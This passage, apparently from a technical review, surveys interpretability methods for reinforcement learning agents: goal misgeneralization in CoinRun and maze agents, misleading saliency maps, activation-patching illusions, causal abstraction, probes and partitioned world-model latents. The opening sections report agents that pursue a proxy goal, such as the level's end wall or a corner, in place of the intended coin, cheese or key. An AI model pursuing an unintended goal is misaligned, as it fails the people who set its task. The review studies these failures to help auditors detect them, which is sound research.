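Small changes in the goal's position may not be enough, however. In the maze, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region of varying size around the corner. A larger region helped, but the agents kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large. So if the key in the maze of Kooi and colleagues had moved by a square or two, their agent might still have learned to go to the corner. CoinRun agents seem to need less variety. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and then trained an agent with coins spread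 over the last 20% of the level, and that agent could find coins anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the CoinRun agent, which used a shared image network for both an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward. Heat maps of what influenced the critic highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. The researchers concluded that the wall seemed more important, but that the coin might still have mattered somewhat. They then compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The coin made no discernible difference, while the estimates were much higher at the end of the level.

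Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to test whether the agent's goal was to reach it. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times the agent reached it. An auditor who had edited a latent feature and watched only the critic would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the actions. This particular mismatch can't arise in the maze agent, because its Q-network both estimates values and determines actions. It could arise in the planning agent, where the reward predictor and the Q-network are separate.

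A swap test also distinguishes only between the explanations it compares. Agent A follows the key instead of the corner, but it might follow any small yellow object. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a more systematic design, with goals and distractors in three colours and four shapes. An auditor of Agent A could use this design and add objects that share only one property with the key.

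Later work has mostly tried to prevent the failure. *CoinRun* reports success with an agent that kept learning from the altered levels without rewards there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training methods in a version of the cheese maze where the designers control how often the cheese leaves its corner.

### Heat maps that seemed to explain the agent

Researchers had already learned to distrust saliency maps, which are heat maps laid over the game screen to show which regions most affect the network's output. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined 46 claims that drew on these maps in 11 reinforcement learning papers. Forty of the claims used the map to explain what the agent had learned, but only 3, or 7%, came with any further experimental evidence.

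Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations using versions of Atari games whose internal state they could edit. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, and a popular explanation was that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and aim at it. The saliency map did highlight the area around the tunnel. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel remained, but its saliency became weaker on the left and stronger on the right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the pattern.

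This shows that the bright patch wasn't a reliable sign of a tunnel. Atrey and colleagues measured the saliency but not the path of the ball, so their result doesn't show where the agent was aiming. Testing the claim about aiming would require moving the tunnel and recording where the agent sends the ball.

The researchers measured behaviour in Amidar, a game where the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to keep track of its route. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. Across the tests, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency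 was only between 0.041 and 0.274. The score evidently affected the agent, but the saliency map could not show how.

In the last test, people watching the game thought enemies near the player were more salient, as if the agent were watching out for them, but they saw this pattern because they expected it. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency, and moving enemies closer or further away had almost no effect.

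Saliency analysis has since become more quantitative. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) sum the saliency of the pixels in each object and track the totals through training. They repeat the analysis with several kinds of saliency map and compare the results with behavioural tests, such as changing the colours in Breakout, but they state that the totals alone can't establish whether the policy uses an object. The same applies to latent plots, which may be easier to believe because they are easier to read than heat maps.

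### Edits that no maze could produce

Interventions can also mislead, most simply when they create an impossible combination of features. An auditor who overwrites the position with a square that contains a wall creates a latent vector that no picture would produce. The Q-network still outputs four action values, but nothing in its training determined what they should be.

Atrey and colleagues distinguish several kinds of change to a picture, and their scheme is also useful for latent edits. A distortion, such as blurring part of the screen, alters the pixels but not the state of the game. Other changes, such as mirroring the whole scene, alter the state but preserve the concept under study. A "fat-hand" intervention unintentionally alters something else that matters. For example, overwriting a position feature that also encodes the walls changes both.

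An auditor can avoid most impossible combinations by copying feature values from real scenes. To test the key feature, they move only the key in the maze, encode the new picture and copy the key feature from it into the original latent vector. In a simulator, they can also measure how far the edited vector is from the full encoding of the new scene. A large distance means either that other features also encode information about the key or that the edit has produced an unnatural latent vector.

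### Effects through a dormant pathway

A realistic source doesn't remove every problem. Copying an internal value from one run of a network into another is called activation patching, and Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how it can give a convincing but false result. Their simplest example is a network that takes a number x, computes three internal numbers and outputs x again:

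h = (x, 0, x), y = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃.

The output comes entirely from h₃. The number h₁ changes with the input but has no effect on the output. The number h₂ would affect the output, but it is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

Suppose the auditor runs the network on 3 and patches in values from a run on 5. Copying h₃ changes the output from 3 to 5, as it should. The auditor could instead patch only along the direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally. The two runs differ by 2 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂, and this patch spreads the difference over both, adding 1 to each. The internal state becomes (4, 1, 3), and the output is 2 · 1 + 3 = 5. This patch also has the intended effect, although the network normally makes no use of h₁ or h₂.

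Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to supply "Mary" at the end of sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone. The researchers searched one layer for a direction that encoded the order of the names. Patching along the direction they found reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, whereas patching the entire layer increased it by 8%.

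They also propose checking a direction by removing the component that can't affect the output. This should make little difference if the feature is genuine, but here the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. At another point in the network, a direction they consider genuine reduced the preference by 140.7%, so on average the output favoured the wrong name. The figure was still 127.5% after the same removal.

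Not everyone accepts the dormant-pathway explanation. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that in the small example, rotating the three internal numbers can turn the misleading direction into the genuine one. They argue that this matters less in a real network, where the rotation would have to mix different components.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a more general account that doesn't depend on the dispute. They prove that if an auditor splits an internal state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. In the small network, the whole state moves the output by +2. The number h₃ contributes +2, the misleading direction +2, and the remaining direction −2. A part can therefore have an effect as large as the whole state's, or larger, if the rest moves the output in the opposite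 direction.

They attribute most of the excess in language models to how researchers search for directions, because a search that rewards ever larger effects tends to find directions whose effects are too large. In one small model, patching a learned direction just before the output had 3.0 times the effect of changing the whole input, and across six small models the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Training the search to match the effect of changing the whole input removed most of the excess. They recommend patching the whole state as the reference, which requires no training and is easy to apply to the maze agent.

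Fixing the partition in advance helps here, because nobody chooses the key feature for how much it affects the actions. This benefit disappears if an auditor searches the uncontrollable part for the numbers that best redirect the agent.

Dormant features can also occur in a partition. The key never moved while agent B learned its policy, so the key feature was nearly constant. The Q-network's weights on that feature started at random values, and training did not require them to become zero or to steer the agent anywhere useful. Overwriting the feature could therefore make agent B turn round or get stuck, whereas in the invented counts it had no effect. An auditor who counted every altered route as a success would wrongly conclude that the agent uses the key's location.

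### Changing one feature without changing another

A feature the agent uses may still affect more than its label suggests. *From Isolation to Entanglement*, published in December 2025, tested this in two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The researchers generated sentences with known voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They extracted features with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal state as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero.

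The features looked well separated by the usual scores. Most predicted only one concept, although each concept was spread over several features. The researchers therefore expected that changing a feature would affect only the concept it predicted. To test this, they set the feature most strongly correlated with a concept to five times its highest normal value, then used a probe on the model's last layer to measure the change in every concept.

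They defined selectivity as the size of the intended change divided by the total of all changes to other concepts. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the type of autoencoder and the correlation between concepts in the training data. At 0.25, the unintended changes add up to four times the intended one. That total covers seven to nine values of the other concepts, such as "past tense" or "science", so a typical side effect would be about half the size of the intended change. A few features had much higher selectivity than the average.

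The researchers also changed two features at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00. So the features didn't interfere with each other, yet changing one still affected several concepts. For example, suppose one edit raises an agent's value for "left" by 2 and for "up" by 1, and another raises "left" by 1 and "up" by 2. Together they raise both values by 3, so the effects add up, even though each edit changes both values.

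The evidence comes from simple generated sentences and very strong edits, and the features were not part of a partition built in during training. It is still a good reason to measure side effects in the maze. The auditor can count how often the agent walks into walls after the key feature is overwritten. If agent A bumps into a wall on 2% of its steps before the edit and 15% afterwards, the feature affects more than the destination, or the edit has pushed the latent vector into a range that the Q-network can't handle.

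Designers can also train for selective edits, as Schrum and colleagues did by including swaps of skill slices in training. A similar loss could train a policy to respond to the key feature, but it would change the agent rather than explain how an existing one works.

### A formal standard and its critics

Causal abstraction is a formal way to state what these tests check. It compares a neural network with a simpler causal model that a person can understand. For the maze agent, that model could compute the next step on a shortest route from three variables: the agent's position P, the walls W and the key's location K. An alignment specifies which latent numbers stand for which variable. The simpler model is an abstraction of the network if intervening on its variables always leads to the same action as the matching intervention on the latent numbers.

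The standard test is the interchange intervention, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) places at the centre of the theory. The auditor runs the agent on one maze, the base, but replaces the key feature's value with its value from another maze, the source. They make the same swap in the simple model by giving K its value from the source. If the simple model now outputs "left", the agent should go left too. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of maze pairs on which the agent and the simple model agree. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that an accuracy of 100% means the simple model exactly abstracts the network, and a lower figure measures how good the approximation is.

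The choice of pairs can inflate this number. If the best first step is the same for both key locations in 70% of pairs, an agent that ignores the key but otherwise moves correctly scores 70%. The auditor should therefore report accuracy on the pairs where the correct action changes, and should count any first step on a shortest route as correct.

A more basic objection concerns the alignment, which many researchers let a computer search for, usually among linear maps of the network's internal state. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the search may use any reversible map, every network can be aligned perfectly with every algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs produce different internal states, so a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from the internal state and carry out the algorithm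 itself.

Their experiments confirm that this problem occurs in practice. Flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on the task with Mary and John in untrained language models with random weights. The experiments also found alignments for small trained models that couldn't do the task. As training progressed, however, simpler maps were enough to reach perfect accuracy, which suggests a good score with a simple map is still informative.

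Restricting the search to linear maps avoids the trivial result, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that neuroscientists disagree about whether such maps allow too much or too little. A partition partly avoids this problem because the designer has already decided which numbers belong to each part, so an auditor can copy a whole part from one maze to another without a learned map. The problem returns if the auditor first trains a flexible network to find "the key direction" within that part.

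A perfect score also doesn't single out one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several algorithms could align with the same network, and that one algorithm could align with several parts of it. In the maze, one model might search for a shortest route from the agent to the key. Another might calculate every square's distance from the key and move the agent to the neighbouring square with the smallest distance. Both give the same action for every combination of P, W and K, so swapping those variables can't distinguish them. Either model is enough for an auditor who wants to know whether the agent is heading for the key, but predicting what happens when part of the network fails would require finding and editing the intermediate calculations.

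Exact agreement is also a demanding standard for a trained network, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that it makes partial or imperfect explanations hard to assess. An accuracy of 88% could mean that agent A makes occasional mistakes throughout the maze, or that it follows the key reliably except when the key is in the bottom half. An auditor should therefore map the failures by the locations of the key and the agent before deciding where the label "key" applies.

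## Partitioned latents compared with ordinary ones read after training

An auditor can train probes on an ordinary latent vector, or edit its values and watch what the agent does, without partitioning it. A designer who partitions the vector has to choose the parts, train the agent with them and then run the same tests to check the labels, so the extra work needs a justification.

### What a probe gets from a scrambled latent

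The earlier encoder outputs (p + w, p − w), mixing the agent's column p with a code w for the wall layout. A person can't read the column from either number alone. But a linear probe trained on states with known columns learns to recover p by taking half the sum of the two numbers, and a second probe recovers w.

Methods that read agents after training work on existing agents and leave their behaviour unchanged. They can also examine every layer of the policy, whereas a partition organises only the latent vector. In the maze agent of Kooi and colleagues, the readable latent values feed a Q-network with about 400,000 unreadable weights. Auditors can look for unwanted information without a partition. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) uses linear probes to measure how much undivided latent vectors reveal about both distractors and the task.

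A probe of an ordinary latent vector finds only what someone thought to look for, and finding a key's location in one part of the vector doesn't show that it is absent from the rest. If the vector is partitioned and the policy receives only one part, information missing from that part can't affect the policy's actions, and the auditor knows this from the architecture. A partition also fixes in advance which numbers to edit, so nobody has to search for a direction that happens to produce a large effect.

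Edits are where a scrambled latent causes the most trouble. Suppose an encoder outputs (p + w, w). A probe for the column subtracts the second number from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). An auditor might try to move the agent by pushing the latent vector in that direction. Adding (1, −1) gives

(p + w + 1, w − 1),

which decodes to column p + 2 and wall code w − 1. The edit has moved the agent two columns and changed the maze. The correct edit for one column is (1, 0), and the auditor can find it by comparing pictures in which only the column differs. In a clean partition, the auditor would simply overwrite the position numbers.

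### Goals and plans found after training

An early example of analysis after training used the cheese maze of Langosco and colleagues. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent trained with the cheese always in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right. Its network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that roughly follows the layout of the maze. They moved the cheese, looked at the grids and picked out 11 channels that tracked it.

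They then replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze and recorded the agent's most likely action at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate. The action changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The difference is causal evidence that the channels pass the cheese's location to the policy. The changes when the cheese was in the same place suggest that the channels also pass on other information.

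Another edit tested whether the agent would head towards the new location, which a changed action alone does not show. Setting one of the 32,768 numbers to a high value often sent the agent to the matching region of the maze. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network also tracks the cheese through mechanisms they had not found.

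They also tested the agent in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so neither "goes to the cheese" nor "goes to the corner" describes it. A simple model using three distances, such as the distance from the decision square to the cheese, predicted the choice with 82.4% accuracy.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in an agent that played Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets and can't pull them back. The agent had no separate world model. Its network kept 32 numbers per layer for each square of the 8 by 8 board and updated them three times before every move.

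The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would next push a box off it and in which direction. Other probes predicted from which side the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe had 160 weights and used only the 32 numbers for that square, yet it did far better than a probe given the same square of the actual board. The network therefore encodes moves that the agent hasn't made yet. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the decoded plans became more accurate.

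To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built 400 levels, each with a short route and a long one. The routes are for the agent in half the levels and for a box in the other half. The agent normally chooses the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and the vector for a direction to the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar size.

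| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong causal evidence, because the edits changed behaviour as the labels predicted, much more often than arbitrary edits did. The random vectors still succeeded surprisingly often in several cases, and their results varied widely. Almost any disturbance along the short route may divert the agent from it. The 400 levels also have limited variety, because the researchers designed 25 of each type and produced the rest by rotating and reflecting those.

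In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a follow-up on a similar Sokoban agent, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) showed that the probes were hardly necessary. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and labelled 59 as path channels, most of which stand for a single direction and become active on the squares where the agent or a box will later move that way. Erasing the stored values of these channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

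Edits to the channels also worked better than edits based on probes. Taufeeque and colleagues got the agent to take a different action in 86.3% of cases by editing the channels for box movements, compared with 82.5% using a probe. For the agent's own movements, the rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. They also used their account of the network to extend its abilities. The agent had trained on 10 by 10 boards, and a 1.4-fold increase in the weights that lengthen a planned path let it solve a 40 by 40 level. The main findings held in four other training runs.

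Nobody trained this network to be readable, so a readable latent space does not by itself show that a partition was needed. The architecture probably contributed, because the hidden layers keep the layout of the board. A convolutional encoder similarly helps the wall grid in the random maze resemble the walls. A robot's joint angles have no natural position in an image.

The Sokoban result also shows a gap in the four-group scheme. The scheme sorts variables of the environment by controllability and reward, but a plan is a fact about what the agent will do. A designer who used the scheme to divide this agent's latent space would have had no label for the plans, which were its most informative contents.

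### Small circuits in DreamerV3

DreamerV3 is an agent that learns a world model and carries information forward from earlier observations. In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka (2025) looked for the circuits, or sets of parameters, that store this information and act on it. The method learns a mask that keeps some parameters and switches off the rest. Keeping as little as 0.16% of the original parameters was enough for full performance on the task. A separate editing method used these circuits to change the agent's behaviour, with an average success rate of 90%.

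The edits are causal evidence that the circuits can control behaviour. The evidence from the masks is harder to interpret, because Sobotka also found that they could improve agents that had not finished training, which means a mask can add skill as well as reveal what the agent already has. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, an analysis of language models, raises the same concern and cites earlier work in which masks made vision networks with random weights perform well. A small circuit that can do the task may therefore not be the one the full agent uses. An auditor could check by switching off only that circuit in the full agent and seeing whether the agent's memory fails.

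### Ball positions and hidden rules

Other studies show mainly that information is present. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, examined two world models of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. DIAMOND generates the next frame by gradually removing noise. Zhang trained probes on 10,000 frames per game and took the true positions from the console's memory. These are the best linear R² scores for Breakout:

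| Probe input | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

A linear probe can't recover the ball's position from the pixels but can recover it from both models, although less accurately in the vertical direction. The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score are not evidence about the models, because a probe on the pixels does just as well. The first stage of IRIS, which only compresses single frames, already reaches 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, so the large transformer adds little.

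To test whether IRIS uses this information, Zhang pushed its fifth layer along each probe's direction by increasing amounts. The predictions changed more as the push grew, with a correlation of at least 0.96. This shows that these directions affect the model's predictions, and Zhang takes it as confirmation that the model uses the representations. However, Zhang measured only how much the predictions changed and didn't check whether the predicted ball moved to where the edit implied. Pushing a network further in almost any direction that affects its output would tend to give a similar correlation, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. A push along a probe's weights can also change other variables, as (1, −1) did in the maze. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the model treats these directions as ball position, and it didn't test an agent's actions.

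In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that sorts objects of four shapes into four buckets. One of two hidden rules determines which bucket accepts which shape, and the agent is told only whether each move was accepted. A good strategy is to guess one rule and switch after a rejection. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the agent's internal states and looked for features that matched concepts such as "the agent chose a circle".

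They selected features that were right at least 80% of the time when active. At least one selected feature was active in 78.5% of the relevant decisions for the chosen shape, and in 100% for the chosen bucket. But when any feature selected for a bucket was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51.3% of the time. This can happen when several features are active on the same correct decisions but each adds different false positives.

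Tan and colleagues did not edit any features, so this is evidence only that the concepts can be decoded. The training also encouraged this result, because the concepts describe the agent's own choices and one term in the autoencoder's loss rewarded features for predicting the agent's action scores. The individual features are more informative. One was active mostly at the start of an episode, when the agent put a circle in bucket 1 and was right about half the time, which looks like a first guess at the rule. Boosting that feature after a rejection and checking whether the agent returned to its first guess would test this reading.

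Even if a probe can read a latent state perfectly, the model may still mispredict the effects of actions, which matters for agents that plan. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested three trained versions of a world model on a simulated running robot. A probe could read the robot's speed from the latent state with an R² of about 0.6. Vakalis then changed the action in both the simulator and the model, and compared the effects on speed five steps later. The model's predicted effects had an R² between −6.33 and −3.36, so predicting no effect would have been more accurate. Five versions of another model had a milder problem, with values near zero.

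In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested three types of model on simple control tasks. Probes usually recovered positions with little error, and agents could earn high rewards, even though the predicted latent states drifted away from the real ones within a few steps. Partitioning the latent space would not automatically fix this. With either kind of latent space, an auditor who wants to explain an agent's planning has to test the model's predictions as well as its encodings.

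### Adding four groups to a finished model

CausalDreamer is a compromise between the two routes, because Jha and colleagues added the partition after most of the training. They started from a 350-million-parameter world model trained on video of 200 tasks. Its encoder turns each frame into a vector v of 4,096 numbers, and a separate dynamics model predicts v for the next frame.

The encoder stayed frozen. Four small networks each read all of v and output one group of 1,024 numbers. The two networks for the controllable groups also receive the previous action. Together the groups form a new latent vector z, again with 4,096 numbers. Training minimises

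L = ‖Q(z) − v‖² + 0.1 · (error in predicting the reward).

The decoder Q rebuilds v from all four groups, so together they should lose little information. The reward prediction uses only the two reward-relevant groups, so training pushes information about the reward into them. The researchers then froze this stage and trained the existing dynamics model to predict z instead of v. The two stages took 72 and 140 A100 GPU-hours.

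To choose actions, a planner draws 256 sequences of 32 actions, adds up the rewards the model predicts for each, and uses the 32 best to guide the next draw. After four rounds, it carries out 16 actions and plans again. Jha and colleagues ran one episode on each of 20 random seeds per task. Scores run from 0 for random actions to 1 for an expert. We averaged the published task scores to get the rows for backgrounds, objects and mazes below.

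| Tasks | Number of tasks | Original model | CausalDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known from training | 10 | 0.175 | 0.199 |
| Altered, all | 6 | 0.246 | 0.307 |
| Altered background or object | 3 | 0.060 | 0.238 |
| Altered maze layout | 3 | 0.432 | 0.377 |
| New environments | 4 | 0.028 | −0.055 |

Both models are far from expert level, and neither does meaningfully better than random actions in new environments. CausalDreamer's average gain on altered tasks came from those with a new background or object, where it scored much higher than the original, which did little better than chance. It scored lower than the original in all three mazes when the layout changed.

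The gain on known tasks is small and uneven. About 70% of it comes from one task, in which a robot finger turns an object. On the other nine tasks, CausalDreamer averages 0.195 and the baseline 0.187. CausalDreamer did better on six of the ten tasks, but it would do at least that well about 38% of the time by chance if each model were equally likely to do better on any task. The researchers report no significance tests.

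To check whether extra training alone could explain the gain, a control model was trained for the same number of steps on the original latent vector. It scored 0.167 on known tasks, below the model it started from. This is useful evidence for the partition, although the control's score covers only half of the seeds. No such control is reported for the altered tasks, where the gain is largest. Extra training alone raised the score on the original finger task from 0.067 to 0.108, so it might account for some of the improvement on the altered tasks too.

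### What CausalDreamer's labels cover

The evidence for the reward labels is the background test, in which 79% and 74% of the change fell in the reward-irrelevant groups, across two tasks with ten seeds each. The test shows which groups a new background mostly changes, but Jha and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether things that matter for the reward stay out of the irrelevant groups.

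There is reason to doubt that they do. The loss rewards the relevant groups for containing reward information but doesn't penalise the irrelevant groups for containing it too, whereas TIA and IFactor both included a term for this purpose. The loss also uses only the reward for the latest step, so there is little reason to expect a relevant group to encode a wall that affects only later rewards. An auditor who looks for the maze layout there may not find it. Its absence from those groups can't by itself explain the poor maze scores, since the planner's model receives all four groups.

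The controllable label has less support. CausalDreamer has no equivalent of the loss that Kooi and colleagues used to keep the agent's position out of the uncontrollable part. The networks for the uncontrollable groups see the whole frame, and nothing discourages them from encoding the robot. The controllable networks don't need the last action to describe its result, because the current frame already shows that result.

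A model can receive the action as an input without representing its effect. *Two Actions from One State* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with another family of world models. All of them receive the action, but after ordinary training on three visual control tasks, their predictions of the effect of changing it were no better than a constant guess. Recorded behaviour shows only one action from each state. Wu and colleagues restored the simulator to the same state, carried out two different actions and trained the model on the difference between the outcomes. This made the effect readable and improved planning.

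The same procedure would also work for auditing CausalDreamer. The auditor would run two different actions from the same restored state, then encode the two resulting frames while giving the controllable networks the same action input. Any difference between the latent vectors would then come from the frames, and the auditor could measure how much of it fell in the controllable groups. Encoding one frame with two different action inputs would show how much those groups respond to the action input alone.

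The labels also stop applying once planning starts. The dynamics model receives the action when it predicts the next state of all four groups. The planner's reward predictor also reads all four groups, so information in an "irrelevant" group can change which action the planner chooses. CausalDreamer therefore lacks the guarantee that TIA and IFactor provide by keeping the irrelevant part from the policy. As a next step, Jha and colleagues suggest restricting which groups the action can affect and which groups the reward predictor can read.

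### What each route costs and covers

Analysing an ordinary latent space after training usually takes less computation than learning a partitioned one. The probes in the Sokoban study had 160 weights each, while CausalDreamer needed 212 processor-hours even though it reused a finished encoder. But later analysis requires more human work. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected 96 channels by hand, and doing the same for a large world model could take far longer. The tools also depend on the network's design. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a common interface for analysing different kinds of world model.

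A partition is somewhat more useful when an agent is retrained. In an ordinary agent, the direction that encoded the key may change with every training run, and the auditor has to find it again. The auditor of a partitioned agent at least knows which part to search, though the axes within it may have changed. A partition may therefore be worth adding for a developer who trains many versions of an agent, but probably isn't for someone auditing a single finished one.

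Partitioning gives every number in a latent vector a label, but the label can be as broad as "uncontrollable and reward-irrelevant" for a group of 1,024 numbers. Analyzing ordinary latents after training gives narrower labels but leaves some channels unexplained. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of their 96 channels, and the cheese agent clearly used more than the 11 channels that Mini and colleagues found. However, analysis after training can extend beyond the encoder. For example, researchers found the Sokoban plans in the layers that compute the next move.

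Neither method reliably reveals features that nobody expected. In a partitioned latent space, an unexpected variable ends up unlabelled in one of the groups, and a probe can't be trained without the variable's true values. Sparse autoencoders do better. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes them as linear probes without known labels, but also notes that their features may not form a complete list. Someone still has to work out what each feature means. Mini and colleagues noticed the cheese agent's competing goals by watching it in thousands of mazes, before they looked inside the network.

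Analyzing a latent space after training doesn't affect the agent's performance unless the auditor edits the agent, whereas partitioning it can improve or reduce performance. CF-JEPA, the partitioned model of Byrd and colleagues, planned much better than its rivals on an arm-reaching task with distracting moving rectangles, but worse than them without the rectangles. CausalDreamer performed well with new backgrounds and badly in new mazes. The performance case for a partition seems strongest when the surroundings are distracting. If a designer expects no distractions, a partition may reduce performance.

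Studies of ordinary agents provide much stronger causal evidence. In the Sokoban and cheese-maze experiments, changing a labelled feature changed the agent's behaviour accordingly. No comparable result seems to exist for the two-part maze agent or for CausalDreamer, where the published interventions changed the image and measured only the latent vector. This difference reflects which experiments researchers chose to run, and a partition should make it easier to edit a labelled feature. The successful experiments also used favourable settings, small grid worlds in which channels line up with squares on the board.

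No published study seems to have compared a partition with analysis after training on the same agent. Jha and colleagues come closest, because both of their latent vectors come from the same frozen encoder. But their background test cuts the original vector into equal parts without first looking for where the background is stored. An analyst could record how that vector changes across many pairs of pictures with different backgrounds, then group the main directions of change as "background". This group might well capture more than 79% of the change, at least for backgrounds similar to those in the pairs.

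A fair comparison would give both methods the same encoder, labelled scenes and amount of computation. Researchers would train a partition for one method and search the original latent vector for the other. With each method, they would identify the numbers or directions that hold, for example, the key's location, and predict how the agent will move when those are edited. The better method would be the one whose predictions were correct more often in new mazes.
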